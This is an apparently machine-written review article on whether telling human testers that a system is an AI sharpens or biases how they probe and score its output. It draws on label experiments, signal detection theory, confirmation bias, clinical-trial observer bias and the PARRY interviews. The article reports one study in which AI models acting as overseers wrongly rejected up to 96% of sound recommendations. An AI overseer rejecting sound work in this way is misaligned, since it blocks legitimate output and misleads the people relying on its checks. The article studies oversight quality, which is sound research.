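# Does telling evaluators that they are probing an AI make their probing sharper or more biased?

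## Blind and informed evaluation of AI systems

People who test an AI system usually know that it is one. For example, a company's testers try to make a chatbot misbehave, or a programmer reviews code that an AI assistant has just written. An *informed evaluator* is someone the organisers of a test have truthfully told that the system is an AI or that the output came from one. A *blind evaluator* questions the system or judges the output without being told either way.

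It is not obvious whether blind or informed testers do the better job. A tester who knows the source can target known weaknesses of AI systems, such as invented facts, but may also find whatever they expect to find. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), which looks at how people edit scientific abstracts, notes that readers often report reading AI text more critically, anticipating errors and checking its facts, while human text can inspire trust or a reluctance to interfere. The extra scrutiny helps when the AI text is wrong, but can only waste effort or do damage when it is sound.

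Evaluation also involves two jobs, probing and scoring. *Probing* means choosing questions, inputs or places to look in order to bring out failures. A tester who knows the source is a chatbot may ask it for references on an obscure subject, because chatbots are known to make references up. *Scoring* means deciding whether an answer is a failure, or how good it is. A reviewer who knows the source may forgive an odd sentence in a colleague's draft but mark the same sentence as an error in a machine's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly distinguishes whether an overseer has access to the signs of a problem from whether the overseer notices them. Good scoring cannot recover a failure that no question brought out. Most experiments on labels measure only scoring, since the experimenter picks the material and everyone sees the same items.

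### Five states of knowledge

"Told" and "not told" are too coarse to describe what evaluators know. The studies place people in at least five positions:

1. The evaluator has no idea that an AI is involved. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed one group of readers pairs of passages marked only "A" and "B", and kept every mention of AI out of the task.

2. The evaluator knows that one or more of the sources are AIs, but not which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test of this kind, in which 11,123 people tried to say which of 50 pictures a human had made. The median participant got 60% right.

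3. The evaluator knows that this particular output is an AI's. Another group in Haverals and Martin's experiment saw the passages under true labels, which credited one to the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other to the language model GPT-4.

4. The evaluator knows this and also knows what tends to go wrong. The mildest version is a general warning that the AI can err, which is what Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested. A list of the system's typical mistakes would be a stronger one.

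5. The evaluator believes, falsely, that a human made the output. Haverals and Martin's remaining group saw the labels swapped.

People who suspect nothing and people who know that an AI is somewhere in the set both count as blind, but they may judge quite differently. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of a human or of an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. People can also suspect AI without a label, as buyers do in the Amazon reviews studied in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Because "blind" describes only what the organisers told people, a careful study also has to measure what those people believed.

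### Label experiments and their comparison groups

Most of the evidence on scoring comes from *label experiments*, which show different people the same material but tell them different things about who made it. Because the material stays fixed, any difference in the verdicts comes from the label. The design depends on people believing the label, and they usually have little reason to doubt it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, collects studies in which people struggle to tell AI work from human work unaided. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, where guessing would give about half.

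An experiment on AI labels can compare the AI label with a human label or with no label. If it compares "an AI wrote this" with "a human wrote this", any difference could come from either belief. Comparing the AI label with no label is closer to the practical question of what happens when someone truthfully tells an evaluator that an AI wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message and attributed it to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. The three versions did not differ significantly in how much they persuaded people.

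The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, an argument that sounds convincing but does not hold up. The average ratings for three of the five groups were:

| What participants were told | Faulty comments | Sound comments | Gap |
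|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| Nothing | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |

Readers distinguished good arguments from bad ones about three times as widely with the AI label as with the human label. Compared with no label, however, the AI label had no detectable effect on how they judged the faulty comments (p = .518), and the gap between good and bad arguments was slightly wider without it. The more natural interpretation is that the human label made readers less wary. A study with only the two labelled groups would have appeared to show that the AI label sharpened people's judgement.

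The result also fits poorly with the common assumption, found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), that readers take unlabelled text to be human-written. Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled group behaved much more like the group with the AI label. What readers assume without a label probably depends on the setting and on how many machine-written comments they think they have read recently.

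Haverals and Martin's figures show the same problem on a smaller scale. Readers who were asked which passage better matched a given style chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The 13.7-point bias they report is the difference between true and swapped labels, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to inform evaluators is the 7.5-point difference between no labels and true ones.

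The design has three further limitations. First, some participants miss or forget the label. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, 82.2% could correctly say afterwards what they had been told. Second, many experiments take all their material from one real source, often human. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out, such a study can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the true source. Third, when only some items in a set carry a warning, the others gain credibility, so a label can change verdicts on unlabelled items.

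### Hits, false alarms and strictness

If informed reviewers report more errors than blind ones, they may be better at seeing errors, or they may be more willing to call something an error. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people who check AI output.

The calculation starts from the *hit rate*, H, which is the share of real failures that an evaluator reports, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, which is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator reports as failures. In the model set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), each output gives the evaluator some impression of wrongness. Faulty outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap because some failures look fine and some sound outputs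 look odd. The evaluator picks a cut-off and reports everything above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The evaluator can catch more failures while raising fewer false alarms only by getting better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, which reduces the overlap.

Two measures follow from this model:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

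The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% becomes roughly −1. Sensitivity is the distance between faulty and sound output as the evaluator perceives them, and at zero the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The criterion shows how much evidence the evaluator wants before reporting a failure. A positive value means the evaluator is reluctant to report, and a negative one means the evaluator reports readily.

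A hypothetical blind reviewer catches 60% of the errors in a set of AI answers and wrongly faults 10% of the sound answers. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. A hypothetical informed reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly faults 30% of the sound answers. The table adds two more hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
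| Blind | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Informed | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Blind, with a lower cut-off | 80% | 24% | 1.53 | −0.07 |
| Better at seeing errors | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The informed reviewer finds 80% of the errors, a third more than the blind reviewer, but is slightly worse at distinguishing errors from non-errors. By flagging errors more readily, the blind reviewer could also have found 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 24% instead of the informed reviewer's 30%.

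Accuracy would not reveal any of this, because if half of the answers are faulty, the blind and the informed reviewer both get 75% of their verdicts right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern among 290 people who judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, with or without AI assistance. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, but neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.

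The picture test shows a much larger shift. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared how people judged their favourite picture with how everyone else judged the same pictures. The hit rate, for correctly calling a human-made picture human, was 87% for favourites and 65% for other people's verdicts. The false alarm rate, for calling an AI-made picture human, was also higher for favourites, at 68% against 46%. The criterion fell by 0.66 while sensitivity rose by only 0.16, which means that liking a picture made people much readier to call it human but only slightly better at telling whether a human had made it.

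Small differences in d′ should be interpreted cautiously, because d′ is independent of the cut-off only if the impressions from faulty and sound items both follow bell curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. In the worked example, the change in c is a much safer finding than the drop in d′ from 1.53 to 1.37. Very short tests can also produce a hit rate of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the totals of faulty and sound items, before calculating the rates.

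### What "sharper" and "more biased" mean

A statement about the source makes an evaluator's scoring *sharper* if it raises d′ and *more biased* if it moves the criterion in either direction. It can do both at once. Lowering the criterion can produce *overcorrection*, where people fault sound output because they know or believe that an AI produced it. Raising the criterion is one cause of *automation bias*, where people accept a machine's output with too little checking.

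Bias in this sense can be justified. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best cut-off, which depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally harmful and half of the outputs are faulty, an evaluator should report a failure as soon as the evidence favours one. If only one output in ten is faulty, the evidence should favour a failure by nine to one. A reviewer who learns that a text comes from an error-prone system therefore has good reason to report failures more readily. Whether this helps is an empirical question. Among 100 answers with 50 errors, the informed reviewer from the example finds ten more errors than the blind one and raises ten more false alarms. With only 10 errors among the 100, the same reviewer finds two more and raises 18 more false alarms.

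The sensitivity measure d′ can't be calculated for probing, because the evaluator chooses what to look at. Sharper probing here means finding more real failures for the same effort. Biased probing means confirmation bias, where the evaluator concentrates questions on the failures they already expect and leaves other kinds unexamined.

Any study of scoring therefore needs sound items as well as faulty ones. If every item is faulty, the study can measure only the hit rate, and a rise from 60% to 80% could belong to either of the last two reviewers in the table. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI models, not people, as overseers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, some sound and some with a planted error, each accompanied by a more or less detailed account of the reasoning. The models caught between 99% and 100% of the errors at every level of detail.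 In the most susceptible model, however, wrongful rejections of sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. A test with only faulty items would have missed this rise, and the model would have seemed nearly perfect.

Research on labels shown to people has had the same gap. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that an earlier comparison of label designs used only misleading AI images, so it could not show how labels affect harmless posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment that did include true claims. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated, but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

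## How knowing the source could change questions, effort and verdicts

Psychologists and medical researchers have long studied how expectations affect questioning and judging. Hardly any of that work concerns machines, but it suggests when truthfully telling testers the source should help them and when it should mislead them.

### Questions that fit the expectation

*Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) reports the classic experiments on biased probing. In the first, 58 students prepared to question a stranger, some to find out whether the person was an extravert and the others whether the person was an introvert. Each student read a short profile of the type and picked 12 questions from a list of 26. Eleven of the questions suited someone already known to be an extravert, such as how the person would liven up a party. Ten suited a known introvert,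 such as what the person disliked about loud parties, and five were neutral. Students in each group picked more of the questions that suited the type they were testing for.

Snyder and Swann then tried to eliminate the preference. They told some students that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that 23 were. The students understood the difference but chose much the same questions. A $25 prize for the most revealing set of questions did not eliminate the preference either. Only two of the 30 students competing for it planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

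In another of the experiments, 40 pairs of students actually held the interviews. Twelve listeners who did not know the hypotheses then heard recordings of the answers alone. They rated the people tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the people tested for introversion. Chance had decided who faced which interviewer, so the questions must have produced the difference. The listeners' blindness did not prevent it, so giving AI transcripts to a blind scorer will not correct for a tester's lopsided probing.

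How bad this is depends on how strong the answers are as evidence. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of getting an answer if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds, so an answer with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged and provides no evidence either way.

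Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is hostile to people and that it is harmless. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Probe | Hostile chatbot gives a hostile answer | Harmless chatbot gives a hostile answer | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "hostile" after a hostile answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what a robot that hated people would say | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ask for advice about a difficult colleague | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% |

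The first probe nearly always gets a hostile answer, which tells the tester almost nothing because a harmless chatbot will also play a hostile role. The second usually gets a harmless answer, which lowers the tester's estimate of the probability that the chatbot is hostile from 50% to 38%. Averaged over both possible answers, the first probe changes this estimate by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 19.

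Many of Snyder and Swann's questions were like the first probe. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, point out that introverts and extraverts alike accept the premise of the party question and give similar answers. Leading questions can also mislead people who overhear them. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that listeners assume the questioner had grounds for asking, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person answering.

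The main objection to the 1978 experiments is that the list pushed people towards bad questions. Trope and Bassok (1982) offered questions that differed in how well they separated introverts from extraverts. Klayman and Ha's summary of this and related work is that people pick reasonably diagnostic questions when they can, though they still prefer questions where a "yes" would support the hypothesis. For example, they might ask a suspected introvert "Are you shy?", which is a good question because an extravert can say no. Interviewers in a later study, *Why and under what circumstances is a hypothesis-consistent testing strategy preferred* (1998), also favoured questions that matched the expected trait but chose diagnostic questions more often than leading ones.

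Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, partly reconciled the two sides. When 49 students wrote their own questions, they still tended to ask about the trait they were testing for, but none of the questions was as leading as those on the 1978 list. In a second experiment, 68 students read that a personality test had classified someone as an extravert or an introvert, and that the test was either very accurate or wrong almost as often as right, then chose eight questions. Those who trusted the test chose an average of 4.7 confirming questions and 3.3 disconfirming ones, and preferred the more leading kind of confirming question. Those who doubted it chose almost equal numbers, 3.9 confirming and 4.1 disconfirming.

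How certain people are of a belief seems to matter, although Snyder and Swann had found no effect of certainty. The results may differ because Snyder and Swann's less certain students had no information about whether the hypothesis was true, whereas Swann and Giuliano's had been given a reason to distrust it. In a third experiment, Swann and Giuliano also found that merely entertaining a belief made evidence for it look more diagnostic. People who choose confirming questions may therefore think they are choosing the best ones.

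Testers who are told "this is an AI" know the source but not how the system fails, so their bias should come from what they already believe about AI failures. It should be worst among those who are most certain of those beliefs. It should also be worse when testers choose attacks from a ready-made list than when they write their own, if the list contains many probes that a sound system would also fail.

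### When it pays to look where you expect failures

Asking about what you expect to find is often a sensible way to test a belief. Klayman and Ha call this the *positive test strategy*, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts the property will be present. They distinguish it from trying to protect a belief, because a positive test can easily prove the belief wrong.

Suppose a chatbot would fail on 50 of 1,000 possible questions. A tester has a theory about which 50 those are, but is right about only 25. If the tester tries a question that fits the theory (a positive test), there is a 50% chance that the chatbot will answer it properly and show that the theory is flawed. If the tester tries one of the other 950, the chance of finding a failure that the theory missed is 25 in 950, or 2.6%. The positive test is therefore 19 times as likely to expose an error in the theory, and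 also 19 times as likely to turn up a real failure.

Klayman and Ha derive the general rule. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out the same share. Write z⁺ for the chance that a positive prediction is wrong and z⁻ for the chance that a negative one is. Then:

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

Positive tests are therefore more likely to prove an imperfect hypothesis wrong whenever the property is present in fewer than half of cases, and their advantage grows as the property becomes rarer. A reasonably good AI system rarely fails, so by this argument an informed tester is right to test the suspected weaknesses directly.

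Positive tests, however, can never find the other 25 failures. The psychologist Peter Wason designed a task around this problem in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and let them try other triples to discover it. People typically guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, heard "yes" every time and grew confident, although the numbers only had to increase. Similarly, a tester who believes that a chatbot invents references to obscure papers could confirm this repeatedly without learning that it also invents references to famous ones.

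The purpose of a test determines which kind of error matters more. Klayman and Ha give the example of a serious contagious disease, where missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person, so doctors should examine people who appear not to have it. Much AI safety testing is closer to this than to ordinary hypothesis testing. One remedy may come from a variant of Wason's task in which experimenters called the two kinds of triple DAX and MED instead of "fits" and "does not fit". People then formed a guess about each kind, tested both guesses with positive tests, and did far better. Similarly, AI testers could be asked to write down where they expect the system to be reliable, and to try to make it fail there too.

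The gain from informed probing also depends on whether the tester's beliefs about the system are right. A tester might have 20 probes and two areas to look in, one where the system fails on 2% of probes and another where it fails on 15%.

| Probes in the 2% area | Probes in the 15% area | Average failures found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.70 | 84% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.48 | 93% |
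| 16 | 4 | 0.92 | 62% |

A tester who knows nothing about the areas might split the probes evenly and find 1.7 failures on average. Putting 16 probes in the weaker area raises this to 2.48, and putting 16 in the stronger one lowers it to 0.92. The gain and the loss are both 0.78, so concentrating the probes finds more failures on average only if the tester is more likely than not to pick the weaker area.

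Knowing that the system is an AI helps a tester choose what to probe only if the tester also knows how current systems fail. Developers work on the weaknesses that people complain about, so the weakest area of an older system can become one of the most reliable in its successor. A tester with outdated knowledge would then do worse than one with none.

In principle, the results should correct a tester who has the two areas the wrong way round, but slowly. Five sound answers in a row have a probability of 44% in the 15% area and 90% in the 2% area, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a mix-up is only about two. After 16 sound answers the ratio is almost ten, but only four probes are left.

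Even the tester who correctly predicts where the AI fails most is more likely to miss rare failures. With four probes in the area where the AI fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing any failure there is 8%, compared with 18% if the probes are split evenly between areas. If the rare failures are the dangerous ones, the strategy that finds the most failures may be the wrong one.

### Suspicion and effort

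Knowing the source could also change how hard people look. Levine, a communication researcher, proposes in *truth-default theory* that people presume other people are honest, because most communication is honest and checking all of it would be impractical. In this theory, doubt needs a trigger and takes effort. Levine's favourite example in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) is a research assistant who poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect the deception. People do better in ordinary lie-detection experiments, where they are right about 54% of the time and guessing would give 50%, but those experiments ask them to look for lies.

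An AI label could act as a trigger of this kind. A reader who assumes that a colleague wrote a report may never think to check whether its sources exist. The parallel is imperfect, since a chatbot's false statement need not be a lie and people may not trust machines by default as they trust other people. Some people may even trust a machine more than a colleague and check less, a problem known as automation bias.

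Warnings make people less inclined to believe what they hear, so they catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest statements. Kim and Levine (2011) found that these gains and losses roughly cancel out. An earlier study of 107 unmarried couples had found that, under certain conditions, suspicion substantially improved people's ability to tell when their partner was lying (McCornack and Levine, 1990). Levine reinterpreted these results after later work separated accuracy on lies from accuracy on truths.

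In a hypothetical case, someone correctly believes 70% of true statements and catches 38% of lies before a warning, then 60% and 48% after it. If half of the statements are lies, accuracy is 54% both times. The warning has moved the criterion and left d′ almost unchanged. As with errors in AI answers, such a shift improves accuracy only when lies are common enough. This fits Levine's view that trust serves people well where honesty is common, and suspicion serves them well where deception is common.

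Stel and colleagues (2020) reported that distrustful people in their experiments rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attributed this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation because popular signs of lying, such as looking away, are close to useless, and relying on them should bring accuracy close to chance, not far below it. The comparison with earlier research is inexact, since many of those studies did not try to make people distrustful. But the reasoning is useful for evaluating AI output. If a tester faults text for a feature equally common in sound and faulty answers, the result should be noise. The tester would do worse than guessing only if the feature were more common in sound answers.

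Having something to check does seem to improve lie detection. Levine argues that people do much better when they can compare a statement with known facts, judge its plausibility in context and ask about it. In *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the type of question the interviewer had asked. This suggests that telling evaluators only that they are probing an AI should mostly produce more accusations, but that it should help them tell true answers from false ones if they have the knowledge and time to verify the answers.

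The adaptive lie detector account, which Levine and Street compare with truth-default theory in *Lie–truth judgments*, gives a somewhat different reason to expect a change in verdicts. It holds that people reason from whatever information they have, roughly as the likelihood-ratio calculation prescribes. A label is then one more piece of information, which should matter most when the output itself gives few clues and little when an error is obvious. The two theories predict much of the same behavior, so it would be hard to decide between them with an experiment on labels.

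Politeness may matter as well. Calling someone a liar may make the accuser look untrustworthy and harm the relationship (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016). The 1998 interviewing research found that people favoured matching questions especially when they wanted to show empathy. A tester who knows that no person is answering has less reason to avoid accusations or show empathy. This should make informed testers ask blunter questions and report failures more readily, whether or not they are better at spotting them.

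### What clinical trials show about verdicts

The best measurements of how knowledge changes a verdict come from medicine. In some clinical trials, one assessor knows which treatment each patient received and another does not, and both judge the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues combined 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes needed judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

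The reviewers compared *odds ratios*, which in these trials are the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded ones, an exaggeration of 36%. For instance, if blinded assessors' ratings gave a ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors' ratings would typically give about 0.51. The average is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), and individual trials varied enormously.

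Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. High agreement between informed and blind evaluators is therefore poor evidence that the information did no harm, because even a few disagreements in the same direction can bias a comparison between two groups, whereas random disagreements largely cancel out.

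A year later, the same team's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) covered outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In the 16 trials the team could analyse, unblinded assessors overestimated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. This made the treatment effect look 68% larger, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%.

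Other methods give less consistent results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) pooled studies that compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials, mixing objective and subjective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01, or practically no bias. This evidence is weaker because the trials can differ in many other ways, and because an assessor's hopes are unlikely to affect objective outcomes such as a count of deaths. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) also treats comparisons within a trial as more reliable, and concludes that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

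*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) examined 858 trials and found no difference in the estimated harms of drugs between those with blinded and unblinded assessors. The ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.94 to 1.07), and 1.01 for subjective harms. This study also compared different trials, but the narrow interval makes a large general bias in reports of harm unlikely. Observer bias may depend on what assessors hope to see, and they may have weaker hopes about side effects than about whether a treatment works.

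Hope could also explain the direction of the bias. In the 2012 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, unblinded assessors reported 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who had the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the controls. They were more lenient with the new treatment, where a good result would have been welcome. In one trial, the bias seems to have been against the new treatment, an oral version of a drug that doctors already gave intravenously.

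Evaluators who know they are judging an AI can hope for different results. A developer's employee may want the system to pass, while an outside critic may want to find faults in it. Telling both that they are judging an AI could make the employee too lenient and the critic too harsh, and an experiment that averaged their verdicts might find no effect.

The trials also compared two groups of patients, whereas AI tests often report a single failure rate. Evaluators who were equally lenient towards two AI models could still rank them correctly but make both look safer than they are. Across all the patients in the 2012 review, unblinded assessors recorded 984 failures and blinded assessors recorded 1,335.

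## Interviewers who were not told a machine was present

In 1971 a group at Stanford University wanted to know whether psychiatrists would find PARRY, its new computer simulation of a person with paranoia, convincing. The group did not tell the psychiatrists that one of the patients they would interview was a program. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explained in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* that judges who know about a program tend to ask questions designed to detect it and neglect questions about paranoia. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, called the detection questions "irrelevant".

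Questions that gave the program away were irrelevant to the group's purpose, which was to find out whether PARRY resembled a paranoid patient, but they are successful probes for someone looking for a program's failures. The group also relied on informal experience, since it never ran matching interviews with psychiatrists who knew a machine was present. The PARRY experiments are therefore good evidence of what blind interviewers overlook, but only indirect evidence of what informed ones would have found.

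### The blind interviews

PARRY searched each typed sentence for signs of hostility. Insults raised its anger variable, threats raised its fear variable, and either raised its mistrust variable. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made sentence to suit these levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing in the interviewer's sentence, it replied with a request for clarification, continued the topic or changed the subject. A "strong" version simulated delusions about the Mafia, and a "weak" version simulated only suspicion.

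Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY, a paranoid computer program, and a real patient by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. Colby and colleagues said they used the teletype to remove cues such as tone of voice. The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages, and some suspected that it did more, but none knew that the group had built a paranoid program. After every reply, they rated the interviewee's paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained their reasons aloud.

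Their comments show how a blind interviewer can explain away a program's faults. When one psychiatrist asked for clarification, PARRY answered "Shouldn't I be?", which made no sense in context. The psychiatrist blamed the question, remarking that it "didn't work too well". A few exchanges later, the same psychiatrist noticed that a reply about gangsters did not follow from the question, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. The overall paranoia rating stayed at 9. Another psychiatrist thought a real patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

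Clinicians who noticed that something was wrong could still misjudge the cause. In informal interviews with early versions of PARRY, three clinicians diagnosed brain damage. The group attributed this to the program's poor language comprehension, which produced off-topic replies that looked like inattention.

Paranoia was a favourable choice for PARRY because psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be evasive. An assistant also helped the program by correcting the interviewers' spelling, since it could not handle typing errors. The comparison used only three human patients, one of whom did six of the interviews, according to *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter about the experiments.

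The group then mailed transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, again without mentioning a program, and 33 returned usable ratings. Each read one interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a non-paranoid patient. Nearly all the ratings for the non-paranoid patients were zero, so the readers were not simply calling everyone paranoid. The table combines the final verdicts of the eight interviewers and the 33 readers.

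| Version of PARRY | PARRY rated more paranoid | Tie | Patient rated more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Excluding ties, 15 of 35 people (43%) rated PARRY as more paranoid than the patient. Colby and colleagues took this as support for PARRY being a good simulation, because 50% would mean that people could not tell the two apart on this scale. But people usually rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient and the weak version as less paranoid, and these large differences offset each other in the total. The versions differed as the group had intended, but neither closely matched the patients.

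### Informed readers of the same interviews

Colby and Hilf next sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and told them that one was of a patient and the other of a computer program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) correctly identified the program. The researchers then tried 100 computer scientists, who might be expected to recognise a program more easily, and 32 of 67 (48%) chose correctly. Both results are close to what guessing would produce, but with samples this small, the true rate in either group could have been around 60%.

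These readers knew that a program was present, but the interviewers whose questions they relied on did not. The readers could not add questions that the interviewers had failed to ask, such as a follow-up to an odd reply or a question on a subject that a patient would understand and PARRY would not. Snyder and Swann's experiment had the reverse limitation, since its blind listeners could not undo the effect of biased questions.

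Colby and Hilf thought that informed interviewers would have done much better. They suggested that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves, and that the 1971 version of PARRY would fail such a test. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1975) explained that the program's main weakness was that it knew too little to pass as a person, though it did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient. A diagnostic interview mostly tests for paranoia and for being a patient, whereas an interviewer trying to detect a program would test whether it could pass as a person. This is the best argument from the PARRY work for telling interviewers the truth, but it rests on the builders' knowledge of their program, not on a trial.

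### The version that replied at random

Poor questions cannot be the whole explanation. The group built another version of PARRY that picked its replies at random from the same stock of sentences. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the program.

The readers also rated the replies from 0 to 9 on more specific dimensions. On *linguistic noncomprehension*, or how badly the patient seemed to misunderstand the interviewer, the random program averaged 2.83 and the patients 0.51. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, reported these ratings alongside an earlier set for the ordinary PARRY. The table shows how far each program's average ratings exceeded those of the patients in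 the same study.

| Dimension | Ordinary PARRY | Random version |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic noncomprehension | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Thought disorder | 1.49 | 2.96 |
| Bizarreness | 1.19 | 2.50 |
| Organic brain syndrome (signs of brain damage) | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The gaps in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last row are not. Specific questions therefore exposed both programs, although asking "which one is the machine?" had exposed neither. The ratings also separated the two programs from each other better, but only on thought disorder and bizarreness. On linguistic noncomprehension, the ordinary PARRY was not significantly better than a program that ignored the interviewer.

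This contrast seems to come from the question the readers were asked and not from whether they knew about a program. The psychiatrists who rated the ordinary PARRY may well have been blind, since they were instructed to rate two "patients" and Colby and Hilf did not report telling them about a program. The readers who had to pick out the program necessarily knew there was one. But readers in the study of the random version were asked both questions, so they also knew, and they still gave that version clearly different ratings. The group never put the same question to both blind and informed readers.

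The ratings were more than enough to identify the random program. If the differences between the paired ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 82% of raters scored the program higher than the patient on linguistic noncomprehension, and about 95% did so on thought disorder. A reader who named the more disordered transcript as the machine would nearly always have been right. These percentages might not hold for other interviews, since only two interviewers produced the transcripts, but they are far above the readers' actual accuracy of 49%.

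One possible explanation is that readers noticed the disordered replies but disagreed about what they meant. Some may have seen a malfunctioning program and others a very ill patient. If nearly all had seen a patient, accuracy would have been well below half. Colby's related explanation was that nobody had worked out how to recognise human behaviour over a teletype, so people accepted almost anything as human. Knowing that a program was present did not help these readers much because they did not know how such a program would fail.

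The group concluded that it should ask judges about particular qualities. In later ratings of linguistic comprehension, where a higher score was better, PARRY improved modestly from 5.25 to 5.48 between two versions, but both scored well below the patients' 7.42. The programmers could not have got this guidance from the question about the machine. In *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1975) call a test that even a random program can pass "weak and nonchallenging".

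### The same partner introduced as human or as AI

To test the PARRY group's belief that informed people ask different questions, researchers can give everyone the same chat partner, tell some people it is human and others it is a machine, and compare what they type. Several experiments have come close to this, but they were about friendship and persuasion, not finding faults.

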